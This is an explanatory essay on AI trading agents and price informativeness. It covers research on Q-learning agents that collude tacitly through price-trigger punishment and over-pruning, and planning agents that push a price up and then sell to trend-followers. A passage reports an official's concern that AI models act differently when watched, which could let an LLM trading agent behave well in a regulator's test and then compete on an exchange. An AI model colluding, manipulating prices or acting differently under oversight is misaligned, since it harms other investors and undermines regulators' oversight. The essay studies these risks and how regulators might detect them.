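In the low-noise market, the agents learned a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price was too far from that level, both trade aggressively for a while, which lowers profits for both. An agent that deviates from cautious trading therefore gains for one period but earns less afterwards.

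Dou and colleagues tested for this by adding a surprise noise order to markets where the agents had finished learning. The agents did not react to an order of about 0.25% of their usual order size. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they punished each other for a price move that neither had caused. Both traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts each time, and then returned to normal over the following periods.

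In another test, the researchers forced one agent to trade more for a single period. It profited at the other's expense, and in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' table and retrained them, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the agents used the price to police each other.

The agents learned to trade cautiously and to punish large price moves without having to work out that a rival might retaliate. Both began by trading aggressively, because aggressive orders earned the most while the other agent was trading at random. Once both were aggressive, their profits fell, and so did the estimated value of trading aggressively after a large price move. Because an aggressive order leads to a large price move, the estimated value of aggressive orders after a moderate price fell too. Eventually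 it dropped below the old estimates for cautious orders, and the agents switched to those. Cautious trading kept the next price moderate and was profitable, so its estimated value rose. After a large price move, aggressive trading still had the highest estimated value, so it became the punishment.

This kind of collusion works only when prices are informative, because an agent can react to its rival's orders only if they show up in the price. Yet the collusion then makes prices less informative, which Dou and colleagues call a paradox in a 2023 draft. Because price triggers depend on informative prices, even perfectly rational traders can't sustain them when noise is high or when few investors ignore the news, as the researchers proved. In the second case the market resembles Kyle's, where informed traders can profit only by hiding their orders in the noise, so their rivals can't see those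 orders either.

### Learned caution when noise is high

The agents also earned more than rivals would in very noisy markets, but this time because they had learned to avoid large orders after some bad luck.

Suppose an aggressive order earns $110 if noise traders are selling and loses $90 if they are buying. The two cases are equally likely, so the order earns $10 on average. A cautious order always earns $8. An agent with a forgetting rate of 0.1 that looks only at immediate profit has correctly valued the aggressive order at $10. If its next aggressive order loses $90, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = $0. The agent then switches to cautious orders, and the estimate stays at $0 because the agent updates an estimate only when it places that type of order. If the aggressive order had earned $110, the estimate would have risen to $20. The agent would have kept placing aggressive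 orders, and later results would have brought the estimate back down.

After a loss, only a random trial can correct the error, and random trials become rarer over time. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. One agent's excessive caution would mostly benefit its rival, but when both are too cautious, both get better prices. The researchers call this form of collusion "artificial stupidity" and the form that relies on price triggers "artificial intelligence".

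When the researchers forced one agent to trade more in the high-noise market, it earned more and the other lost, as before. But the other agent did not retaliate, and the first immediately returned to its cautious orders. It was giving up profit even though trading more would not have been punished.

A firm could therefore gain by using a better algorithm than its rival. Lowering α reduces the bias because each piece of bad luck then counts for less. When both agents had a very low α, the extra profits largely disappeared. Dou and colleagues reply that if one firm upgraded, others would follow until all of them earned less. In another experiment, agents that could also choose their own α settled on high values. But trading firms choose their own software and already compete to improve it, so collusion that depends on every firm learning badly seems less likely to last than collusion backed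 by punishment.

Collusion is weakest at moderate levels of noise. As noise rises from a low level, prices reveal less about what the other agent did, so punishment works less well. Over-pruning dominates only once noise causes losses large enough to make agents permanently avoid aggressive orders. In the markets with many investors who ignored news, price triggers dominated when noise orders had a standard deviation below about 3, and over-pruning dominated above about 20. For comparison, the rivals' combined orders had a standard deviation of about 310. Goldstein describes the outcome in the middle range as not collusive, although the paper reports average profits somewhat above the competitive level throughout.

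### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in these experiments only reacted to past results. In a second working paper, *Financial market fragility in the era of AI planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave Q-learning agents extra structure that helped them anticipate future events, and added traders who follow price trends. Goldstein summarises the results in a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum.

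When an asset's fundamental value rose, the agents bought enough to push the price above it. Trend-followers bought as the price rose, and the agents then gradually sold until it fell back to fundamental value. The agents made money on both the rise and the fall, again without communicating. A mechanism similar to the price triggers helped sustain the scheme, though Goldstein says it was not enough on its own.

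This is harder for a reader to correct for than cautious trading. If agents always under-react by the same proportion, she can learn the proportion and scale the price up. But if they overshoot and then sell, the same price can correspond to different values at different times. A share priced at $17 might be worth $17 after the agents have finished selling, or $16 while they are still pushing the price up. She would need to know what stage the scheme had reached as well as how the agents usually trade.

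Goldstein's summary charts the price path but does not give the size or frequency of the overshooting. The scheme works only if there are enough trend-followers to exploit. Ouyang and Sui's language-model agents bought shares because the price was rising, even when they knew what the shares were worth, so AI agents could fall victim to such a scheme as well as run one.

### From the simulation to an exchange

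A table of 46,500 numbers is much simpler than what a large trading firm would probably use. Dou and colleagues chose it partly because they could see how it worked. More capable agents might learn that caution reduces their profits, which would weaken over-pruning, but they might also be better at punishing rivals. When the researchers gave their agents more information about past prices, values and orders, price-trigger collusion became stronger.

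There is little evidence from more complex learners, and most of it comes from other settings. The language models in Lee and Park's pricing experiment earned well above competitive profits, so collusion does not require a lookup table. But those models sold products at prices their rivals could see, whereas traders have to infer one another's orders from a noisy price. *ABIDES-MARL* used neural networks in a version of Kyle's market, but with only one informed trader it could not test for collusion. Dou and colleagues cite work by Assad and others on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion in real markets, but petrol prices are also posted in public.

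The time the agents needed to learn is a more serious problem. They took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second of a New York trading day, that is between three and 8,500 years. At one per millisecond, it is between a few hours and about eight and a half years. But the agents also learned the asset's true value at the end of every period, and Dou and colleagues suggest thinking of the assets as options and futures about to expire. If one expired each trading day, even 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years.

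A firm could train its agent in a simulator, since all 1,000 runs of an experiment took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But it would have to train against copies of its own agent or guesses about its rivals, and the experiments don't show whether two agents trained separately would collude when they met. Two agents with different forgetting rates did earn substantial extra profits, but they had learned together.

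The results also depend on how the market maker sets prices. When few investors ignore news, the market maker sets prices much as in Kyle's model. Price-trigger collusion then disappears, but over-pruning persists. The main results also held when the market maker was a Q-learning agent.

That market maker had no rivals to collude with, but Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied several Q-learning market makers that set prices for clients who may be informed. According to Dou and colleagues, these market makers gain market power through algorithmic collusion and use it to protect themselves against better-informed clients. The market makers keep no record of past prices, so they can't be using price triggers.

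Collusion among market makers would affect readers differently. In the drug company example, a competitive market maker sells at $16 and buys at $14 before the first order arrives. Colluding market makers might charge $16.50 and pay $13.50. The midpoint would still be $15, so a reader could find the best estimate. But a trader who thought the share was worth $16.20 would no longer buy, so the price would not reflect her information.

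Goldstein argues that there is much less reason to worry about whether laboratory results carry over to real markets when the subjects are AI agents. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". This is true of a Q-learning agent, whose table doesn't record whether it is in an experiment. However, the simulation may still not resemble a real market. An agent trained on assets whose value becomes known after every trade would behave the same way in a real exchange that also revealed values after every trade, but few exchanges do.

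The claim is also much weaker for language models. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting experiment, several models recognised the study from its instructions. Breeden, of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that AI models behave differently when people are watching them, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞). She said this in a speech, comparing the models to teenagers, so it is an official's concern and not a research finding. But a trading agent built on a language model could in principle compete in a regulator's test and hold back from competing on an exchange.

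### Collusion without intent

When human traders collude, investigators look for messages, meetings or other signs of a plan. Dou and colleagues argue that antitrust enforcement depends on such evidence because people usually need to communicate to collude. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, also applies to collusion in financial markets. Two Q-learning agents could collude without leaving this evidence, since they exchange no messages and have no plan to restrain competition, and their owners may have told them only to seek profit.

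In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion because the word means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves deny that there is any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word's ordinary meaning, but Dou and colleagues use an economic definition, under which traders collude when they earn more than they would in competition and any of them could gain in the short term by trading more, at the others' expense. The behavior makes prices less informative under either definition.

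An investigator can ask a human trader why he bought so little, and might find an email showing that he was keeping to a deal. If an AI agent's owner handed over the complete table and trading record, the investigator would still find no deal. Disclosure would still help, because she could look up what the agent does after a large price move and find the punishment, but she would need a law that prohibited the punishment itself.

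The economist Joseph Harrington has raised the possibility of defining collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, even without an agreement. This definition would cover price triggers in trading but not over-pruning, which involves no punishment. A rule against over-pruning would be difficult to write because it would in effect require firms to trade more aggressively, and a firm might have good reasons for caution, such as limited capital.

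Manipulation raises the same difficulty. Goldstein notes that people have thought it hard for human traders to coordinate, without explicit communication or intention, on pushing a price up and then selling. The planning agents coordinated this way without either. He suggests that regulators may need a different approach for algorithms.

Regulators have become more concerned about autonomous trading agents. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined risks from firms' use of AI in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. He warned that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's news summary of the same title. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets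 at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 12 November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall said these agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The warnings concern what agents could do, and neither Hall nor the researchers have identified a case on a real exchange.

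### What prices and orders can show

In Kyle's model, a regulator can't detect a cartel from prices alone, because two colluding insiders place the same total order as one insider working alone and so produce the same prices. In both cases, the price removes half of the uncertainty about value.

Records of each account's orders would show that there were two traders, but similar orders would not prove collusion. Two rivals with the same information also place identical orders, each buying 71 shares per dollar of mispricing. The regulator would learn more by checking whether either trader could have earned more by buying more. This check requires the price impact of an order and the asset's value, once that is known. Each cartel member buys 50 shares per dollar of mispricing, although 75 would be most profitable given what the other is doing. Each rival already buys the most profitable amount,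 71 shares.

This test needs no evidence about motives and would detect both kinds of collusion, but it would also flag traders who hold back because they dislike risk or have little money. To distinguish price triggers from such caution, the regulator could check how an agent trades after surprising price moves. In the experiment, agents ignored very small surprises and reacted about equally to all larger ones. A trader responding to risk would more likely adjust gradually, and would have no obvious reason to trade a new asset more aggressively because the last one's price had moved too far. Over-pruning produces no such pattern, so it would be hard to distinguish from caution without running the agent in a simulator.

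Manipulation by planning agents should be easier to spot, because the price overshoots and then falls back without any news. But trend-followers alone can produce the same price pattern, so the regulator would again need account records to see who bought early and sold to the crowd. Even then, an informed trader who bought on good news and sold when the price went too high would have a similar record. That trader's selling would have helped return the price to fundamental value, so the regulator would have to establish whether the early buying had pushed the price above that value.

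## Whether AI traders bring new information into prices

Competition between informed traders makes a price more informative only if somebody has paid to become informed. In the earlier example where research cost each trader $1,500, only two could afford it, and the price removed 67% of the uncertainty. If AI cut the cost to $300, nine traders could afford it, and the price would remove 90%.

Language models have made some kinds of research cheaper, such as reading company reports. Other kinds are still expensive, and cheaper reading can make them unprofitable.

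### Why a price can't reveal everything

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a price can't reveal everything traders have paid to learn. If it did, each trader would do just as well by skipping the research and reading the price. But if they all skipped it, the price would contain no information, and research would be worth paying for again. A market without noise therefore has no equilibrium unless research is too expensive for anyone to buy.

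In their model, an asset's value has two parts. Anyone who pays a cost, c, can learn the first, and nobody can learn the second in advance. Traders who don't pay rely on the price, and have seen enough past prices and outcomes to know how the price relates to the asset's value. Random changes in the asset's supply add noise to the price, as noise traders would, so a high price may reflect good news or just a shortage.

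Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups are equally well off. At that point:

Var(v | price) / Var(v | research) = e^(2ac)

The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who has only the price with that of someone who has done the research. The a on the right measures how much traders dislike risk. If a fund counts its money in millions of dollars, a = 2 means it would pay about $10,000 to avoid a coin toss in which it would win or lose $100,000.

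If research costs $100,000, c is 0.1 and the ratio is e^0.4, or 1.49, so someone who sees only the price has 49% more uncertainty than someone who did the research. If the research costs $20,000, the figure is only 8%. If the research removes half of the uncertainty about the asset, seeing the price removes 25% of that uncertainty when research costs $100,000 and 46% when it costs $20,000.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. Extra noise hides informed orders, which makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until the price is exactly as informative as before. If small investors' AI agents trade more or less at random, they may therefore do less harm than expected, at least once other traders have had time to respond.

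### Quick guesses and slow research

Grossman and Stiglitz's traders all learn the same thing at the same time. Real research takes time, and *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017; journal version 2018) shows that this can reverse the result. The model has two signals. A cheap "raw" signal, such as a program's instant reading of a press release, arrives first and is either correct or pure noise. A more expensive "processed" signal arrives later and reveals which.

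In the drug company example, shares are worth $10 or $20 and the price is $15. The raw signal is good, and signals like it are real three times in four. A specialist pays for the processed signal. If nobody has traded on the raw signal, the price is still $15 when she gets the processed one. Three times in four, she learns that the good news is real and makes $5 a share. Otherwise she learns nothing and doesn't trade. Her average profit is $3.75 a share, before counting the effect of her own orders on the price.

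Now suppose fast traders have already bought, and the price is $18.75. If the news is real, she makes only $1.25. If it is noise, the share is worth $15 on average, so she makes $3.75 by selling at $18.75. Her average profit falls to about $1.88, half what it was, and she may decide the research isn't worth its cost.

If the raw signal were real only one time in four, fast traders would help the slow researcher. Her average profit would rise from $1.25 a share to $1.88, mostly from correcting their mistakes. A program that reads the news well is therefore more likely to discourage slow research than one that reads it badly.

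Dugast and Foucault also work out how many traders buy each signal when information sellers compete. The table shows their results, converted into shares of uncertainty, for an example in which the raw signal is real 75% of the time. The middle row comes from their formulas.

| Cost of the raw signal | Uncertainty removed soon after the news | Uncertainty removed later |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to buy it | 0% | 68% |
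| Just low enough to end slow research | 45% | 45% |
| Free | 56% | 56% |

Cheap raw signals make the price informative sooner. But in the last two rows nobody buys the processed signal any more, so no further information enters the price, and it ends up less informative than it would have been without fast traders.

In this model, making the processed signal cheaper never makes the later price less informative, so the outcome depends on which cost AI reduces more.

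Dugast and Foucault (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance*, using a different model in which some funds search large datasets for predictors of what assets will pay. More data make the best predictors more precise but can also lead funds to put less effort into searching. On balance, according to Galanis, abundant data make prices more informative.

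### What fast algorithms did to research

Most evidence from real markets concerns older trading algorithms, which are fast but usually follow rules that people wrote. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of the news in scheduled company announcements entered share prices during the month before. Suppose a share rises by $10 from a month before an earnings report to the days just after it. If $4 of that rise came before the report, the price already contained 40% of the news.

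In Weller's sample of 54,879 stock-quarters (each is one company's shares over one quarter), prices contained 9 to 13% less information for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. That would reduce the 40% in the example to about 35 or 36%.

A likely reason is that some algorithms detect informed traders' orders and trade ahead of them. An analyst who has studied a company for three weeks may need several days to buy all the shares she wants. If these algorithms recognise her first orders and push up the price, she pays more for the rest, and her next study may not be worth doing.

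*Tick Size Tolls* (2018) examined the question using the tick size, the smallest amount by which a quoted price can change. A larger tick makes speed less valuable. The study also concluded that algorithmic trading before earnings announcements makes prices less informative.

Other research finds that algorithms improve prices. Galanis cites a 2014 study by Brogaard and colleagues, in which high-frequency traders, who use very fast programs, helped prices reflect information. But these traders' orders predicted price changes only seconds ahead. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) found that share prices almost always jump when companies announce earnings, and that since 2016 the returns from trading after the announcement have been consistent with efficient pricing.

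These findings are compatible because they cover different periods. Algorithms can bring a published number into the price within seconds and still discourage people from working it out a month earlier. Weller himself accepts that algorithms are important for getting available information into prices.

AI agents could speed up the use of public information by reading announcements, or discover new information by studying satellite images. Goldstein describes work in progress that assumes human traders have sources of information that algorithms lack, while AI agents are better at learning from prices. If so, the agents would get more out of other people's research without paying for it, and the people doing that research would earn less.

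### Funds that read with language models

The best evidence on generative AI comes from hedge funds. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, couldn't observe which funds used it, so they inferred its use from trades. They had ChatGPT score transcripts of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Then they tested how much better they could explain each fund's changes in holdings by adding these scores to ordinary financial data.

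By this measure, 21% of hedge funds were using generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. A fund could agree with ChatGPT without having used it, but a survey of 33 of the funds gave similar figures, with 63% using it by 2024.

The gain of 2 to 4% a year mentioned earlier is the difference in abnormal returns between funds at the 75th and 25th percentiles of reliance on AI. Trades in the direction ChatGPT's scores suggested returned 2.57% a quarter on average, compared with 0.35% for trades in the other direction. Neither other investment companies nor small or young hedge funds gained significantly. Using a public tool profitably seems to require data and skilled staff.

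Sheng and colleagues also found that shares traded more heavily by AI-reliant funds reacted more strongly to earnings news on the day it came out and the day after, and drifted less over the following three months. This suggests that prices reflected the news sooner. In 2022, these shares also had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, and the effect was seven times as large on earnings days. Market makers widen that gap when they expect informed orders. The effect on the gap had disappeared by 2024, possibly because most funds had the same tool by then.

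If many funds have the same AI tool, profits from using it should fall. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4's scores of news predicted how share prices would drift afterwards, especially for small companies and bad news. In a later version of their study, returns from trading on such predictions declined as more people used language models. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, report that AI-driven hedge funds outperformed others in the early years but that this lead shrank, even for early adopters. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, they counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques, so some of these funds may have used AI more than others.

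Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts that profits fall when research becomes cheap and prices improve. Falling profits don't prove that prices have become more informative, though, because a strategy can also stop working for unrelated reasons. A study of ChatGPT outages provides more direct support. According to Singapore Management University, the study's measures of price efficiency imply that the benefits of trading with ChatGPT may outweigh the risks.

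Nearly all of this evidence concerns better or faster reading of what companies and journalists had already published. A fund that understands an earnings call better than other investors still brings new information into the price. But Sheng and colleagues point out that hedge funds with AI tools might also spend less time gathering private information, for example by talking to company insiders. Their tests follow prices for only about three months after each announcement, so they would not detect prices becoming less informative about profits several years away.

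### What managers learn from their own share price

An AI trader that interprets an earnings call better than others may bring new information to the market, but little of it will be new to the managers who gave the call. Revelatory efficiency, the extent to which prices give decision-makers information they lack, therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers usually measure how much more a company invests when its share price is high, on the theory that managers who learn from prices will respond to them.

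The results conflict. Yan (2019), a Duke University doctoral dissertation, found that companies' investment responded less to share prices where algorithmic trading was heavier, and that their operating performance later got worse. *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity* (Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev, 2022) found that algorithmic trading as a whole made investment respond more to prices, and that performance improved.

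A later paper by the same three researchers, *The good and evil of algos*, suggests a partial explanation. Algorithms that supply liquidity, by posting prices at which others can trade, encourage research, and investment responds more to share prices. The opposite holds for algorithms that demand liquidity by trading against prices already on offer. The overall effect could depend on the mix of algorithms in the sample.

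This measure can pick up companies that learn nothing from their share price but invest more when it is high because they can raise money cheaply. The link with later performance makes learning more plausible but doesn't prove it. These studies also predate LLM agents, which could affect managers differently.

Suppose a manager knows her company's operations thoroughly but is unsure about demand for a new product. The share price rises by $4, and the company is worth $4 more than investors had thought. She thinks two explanations are equally likely: traders discovered that demand is strong, or language models found encouraging details in the company's own annual report.

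Suppose a share is worth $4 more, and AI traders raise its price by that amount. They may have found information the firm's manager lacks, or they may have relied on a report she wrote. An investor doesn't need to know which, since the share is worth $4 more either way. The manager does, because she should raise her own estimate by $4 if the information is new to her and by nothing if it came from her report. If she can't see the traders' reasoning and the two cases are equally likely, she raises her estimate by $2. If a new factory makes sense only when her estimate rises by at least $3, she won't build it, even when the traders have found new information and she should. Opacity therefore leads to a bad decision even though forecasting efficiency is perfect.

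She could also make the opposite mistake and build a factory that nobody needs, because she took the rise as independent confirmation when the models were only responding to her own optimism.

If a human-run fund had just bought a large stake, she could call and ask what it liked about the company. An AI agent's owner may not know why it bought. But she has the report and can obtain many of the models the agents use, which gives her an advantage over other readers. Before publishing, she could ask several models how the report should change the share price. If they predict a $4 rise and the price then rises by $4, the increase probably reflects how the models interpret the report. If they predict no change and the price still rises by $4, she has more reason to think that somebody knows something about demand.

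Sheng and colleagues similarly use ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls to explain funds' trades. The manager's test would be rough because funds add their own data and instructions. She would also need many reports to learn how closely the models' predictions match the market's response.

### When officials act on the price

When officials base decisions on prices, those decisions can also change what traders have reason to find out. In the earlier example of a bank rescue, the price couldn't show whether the bank needed the money, even though traders already knew its condition. If traders have to pay to learn the bank's condition, the expected rescue also removes their reason to do so.

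Suppose a bank is equally likely to be healthy, with shares worth $60, or in trouble, with shares worth $30.

| Chance that officials add $30 a share if the bank is in trouble | Price before any research | Profit per share from knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $45.00 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $52.50 | $7.50 |
| 100% | $60.00 | $0 |

As a bank's rescue becomes more likely, traders can earn less by investigating the bank. If the rescue is certain, even very cheap AI research isn't worth buying, so an official who relied on traders to investigate learns nothing from the price.

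Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein concluded in 2015 that governments should limit how far they rely on market prices, so as not to damage the information in them. This is awkward for an official in a crisis, when the price may be her most up-to-date evidence. The limit works only if traders believe she will keep to it.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin described a related problem for central banks in 2018. A central bank tells markets what it expects to do with interest rates, and also uses market prices to learn about the economy. If traders base prices mainly on what the bank says, those prices may reflect the bank's own opinions back to it.

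Language models could strengthen this reflection. If many dealers used them to turn central bank documents into trading signals, as in FMSB's currency scenario, a move in bond prices after a speech might contain little more than the models' interpretation of it. The central bank could run the speech through similar models in advance and study only the part of the move they did not predict. That part would include noise as well as traders' own knowledge.

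## What opacity does to the arguments for market efficiency

Most people who rely on a price have never measured how informative it is, but trust it because of a general argument that markets are efficient. Economists have made several such arguments, and opaque AI traders weaken some of them much more than others.

### Prices are hard to beat

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. This definition was too vague to test, so he turned it into a claim about returns. Economists work out the normal return on a share, which is what investors should expect given its risk. In an efficient market, nobody can use the available information to earn more than the normal return on average.

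Fama named three conditions that would guarantee efficiency: trading is free, information is free, and everyone agrees on what the information means for prices. No real market meets them, but he thought a market would still be efficient if enough investors had ready access to the information and none could consistently judge it better than the market does. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* adds that efficiency follows naturally from competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

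The argument that prices are hard to beat doesn't depend on why anyone trades, so it still holds when AI agents' reasoning is opaque. If people can't predict where the agents will push a price next, they can't profit by trading ahead of the move.

Simonian (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* that a market is not efficient if two models, one analysing text and the other price patterns, produce values for the same share that differ by more than the cost of trading. But Fama had already argued that disagreement among investors implies inefficiency only if some of them consistently judge better than the market. Two models can produce different values without either being consistently more accurate than the market.

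Testing the argument is harder, because every test needs a model of normal returns. Suppose a fund earns 9% a year and the model puts the normal return for its risk at 7%. Either the market overlooked something or the model understates the risk, and we can't tell which from the fund's record. Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, concluded that this joint hypothesis problem would probably always prevent precise statements about how efficient a market is.

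AI traders could make normal returns harder to model. If thousands of agents hold the same shares and might all sell after a faulty update, investors should demand a higher return on those shares. A researcher who finds a higher return can't easily tell whether it compensates investors for that risk or shows that the shares are mispriced, especially if no such update has happened yet.

Tests also take a long time. If the fund's returns typically differ from normal by 6 percentage points a year, it takes about 36 years of data to distinguish an extra 2 points a year from luck. Model updates make such long records less useful. According to Simonian, investors can test a strategy built on a language model only if they freeze the model or finish before the next release.

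Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying the few days around an announcement. A normal return of 7% a year is about 0.03% a day, so even a bad model of normal returns hardly affects the result. Fama considered these event studies the most direct evidence on efficiency, and they would work equally well in a market full of opaque agents. But they measure how quickly prices respond to news, not whether prices are at the right level.

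Fama discusses models by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers in which prices drift far from fundamental value and return very slowly. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $110 and typically moves by $1.50 a day. If the error shrinks by 0.2% a day, the correction lowers the price by only 2 cents on the first day, which is almost impossible to detect among the usual daily moves. Half the error remains after 16 months. Fama and Kenneth French found signs of such reversals in three- to five-year returns between 1926 and 1985, but the signs disappeared when they left out the years up to 1940.

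### Traders with wrong beliefs lose their money

The market selection argument says that bad traders run out of money, so the price comes to reflect the beliefs of good ones. It seems ideal for opaque traders because it doesn't depend on how they reason. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that it "does not matter through what process of reasoning or motivation" a firm succeeds. Milton Friedman made a similar argument about firms in 1953, and Paul Cootner applied it to share prices in 1964.

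*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows how selection works in a simple market. Each day, traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if some event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides her money between the contracts in proportion to the probabilities she gives the two outcomes. The price of the first contract is then the average of the traders' probabilities for the event, weighted by their wealth.

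Suppose the true chance is 60%. Clara believes 60%, David believes 75%, and they start with equal wealth, so the price is 67.5 cents. Clara's wealth relative to David's falls by 20% each time the event happens and rises by 60% each time it doesn't. If the event happens on 60 of 100 days, she ends up with 0.8⁶⁰ × 1.6⁴⁰, or about 224, times as much money as he does, and the price is within a tenth of a cent of 60 cents.

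Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved much more general results. If some traders have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs are or become correct survive, provided that:

- markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome
- all traders are equally patient
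- the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits

Patience matters because traders who spend less keep more to invest. Suppose David puts the probability at 65% and spends 0.2% of his wealth a day, while Clara spends 1%. His mistake costs him about 0.5% a day relative to her, but he gains 0.8% by spending less. He eventually owns nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at his estimate of 65 cents. An AI agent that reinvests all its profits would have the same advantage.

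Incomplete markets can also favour the trader with less accurate beliefs. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period, but one of them believes it triples. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return. By the tenth period, the realist has about 2.5% of their combined wealth. She could have profited from his mistake if the market had offered a contract for betting against it.

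If nobody's beliefs are correct, selection can even make a price less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases. Suppose the true chance is again 60%. One trader believes 50% and has two thirds of the money, and the other believes 80% and has the rest. The price starts at the correct 60 cents. The second trader's error is larger, so he gradually loses his money and the price falls to 50 cents.

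These results concern traders with different opinions. Blume and Easley admit that theorists have little to say about traders with different private information. Their best example is one elaborate model in which better-informed traders drive out others under some conditions. This is a large gap in the argument, since private information is much of what people hope to learn from prices.

AI agents often trade other people's money, so they can also keep influencing prices after they lose money. Friedman allowed that a losing business could survive with new money from outside. A brokerage customer whose agent loses $500 can top up the account from her salary, and new customers may arrive faster than old ones leave. The agent's influence on prices then depends more on marketing than on accuracy.

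Model updates interrupt selection before it has finished. If David believes 65% and is as patient as Clara, his share of their combined wealth typically falls from 50% to only 42% in a quarter of 63 trading days. About a third of the time, he ends the quarter with more than she has. If an AI agent manages his money and the vendor then replaces its model, the new model trades with that money regardless of how good its beliefs are. Selection can still favour owners who choose their vendors well, but it would take much longer.

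An agent with correct beliefs can also go broke because of its goal. Suppose an agent knows that a contract costing 50 cents has a 60% chance of paying out. If its only goal is to maximise expected profit, it should bet everything every day. Its chance of having any money left after ten days is 0.6%. The theorems exclude such traders by assuming that everyone will go to great lengths to avoid losing everything.

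Opacity matters here because it delays the owner in replacing a faulty agent. She could replace her agent the day she saw it misreading dates, but with only its results, she needs about 1,500 trading days, or six years, to distinguish David's 65% from Clara's 60% with reasonable confidence.

### Arbitrage corrects mistakes

An arbitrageur buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones, which moves prices back towards fundamental value. She can do this whatever caused the mispricing, but she needs to recognise it, have money to trade with and be able to wait for the price to correct. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that arbitrageurs often can't wait, because they mostly manage money for people who don't understand their strategies.

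The following example uses their numbers, converted into dollars. A company has a million shares worth $100 each, but pessimistic noise traders on their own would push the price down to $70. Arbitrageurs have $20 million and think a further fall is unlikely, so they invest all of it and raise the price to $90. The noise traders then become more pessimistic and would pay only $60. For every dollar the arbitrageurs lose, their investors withdraw another 20 cents.

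| | Before | After the gloom deepens |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $90.00 | $76.36 |
| Arbitrageurs' money | $20.0 million | $16.4 million |
| Shares they hold | 222,000 | 214,000 |
| Return from waiting until the price recovers | 11% | 31% |

The arbitrageurs sell shares just when buying has become most profitable. The price would have fallen only to $80 if they could have kept $20 million invested, and to $72 if investors had withdrawn a dollar for every dollar lost.

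Investors in this model are reasonable to trust a manager less after a loss, because they can't tell whether she was unlucky or incompetent. If they knew she was competent, they would infer from the same loss that the shares were now a better buy. An AI fund that can't explain its losses is therefore likely to face larger withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny also expect investors to leave new funds faster than established ones, and a fund that has just updated its model is in some ways a new fund.

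In their model, arbitrageurs make money on average and usually move prices in the right direction. Some hedge funds also prevent investors from withdrawing for one to three years. Arbitrage is most likely to fail when prices are already far from value.

Even a human arbitrageur with plenty of money has less reason to trade against AI agents if she suspects they know something she doesn't. Suppose she values a share at $100 and agents have pushed the price down to $90. If they are wrong, the price will return to $100. If they have found something she missed, the share is worth only $80. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they are right, she expects to gain $8 a share by buying. At 25% she expects to gain $5, and at 50% she expects to gain nothing.

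Her risk also grows with her doubt. If she sizes her position by dividing the expected gain by the variance, as many investors roughly do, she buys less than a third as many shares when her doubt is 25% as when it is 10%. If she knew the agents' true reasons, she would know whether to buy heavily or stay away, so opacity directly weakens the correction.

A trader who can't tell a pricing mistake from information might even trade in the same direction as the mistake. *Chasing noise* (Mendel and Shleifer, 2011) models a market where most traders are rational "outsiders" who see only the price. They want to follow informed traders and bet against noise traders, but can't tell the two apart. When noise traders are rare, outsiders do best by treating most price moves as information.

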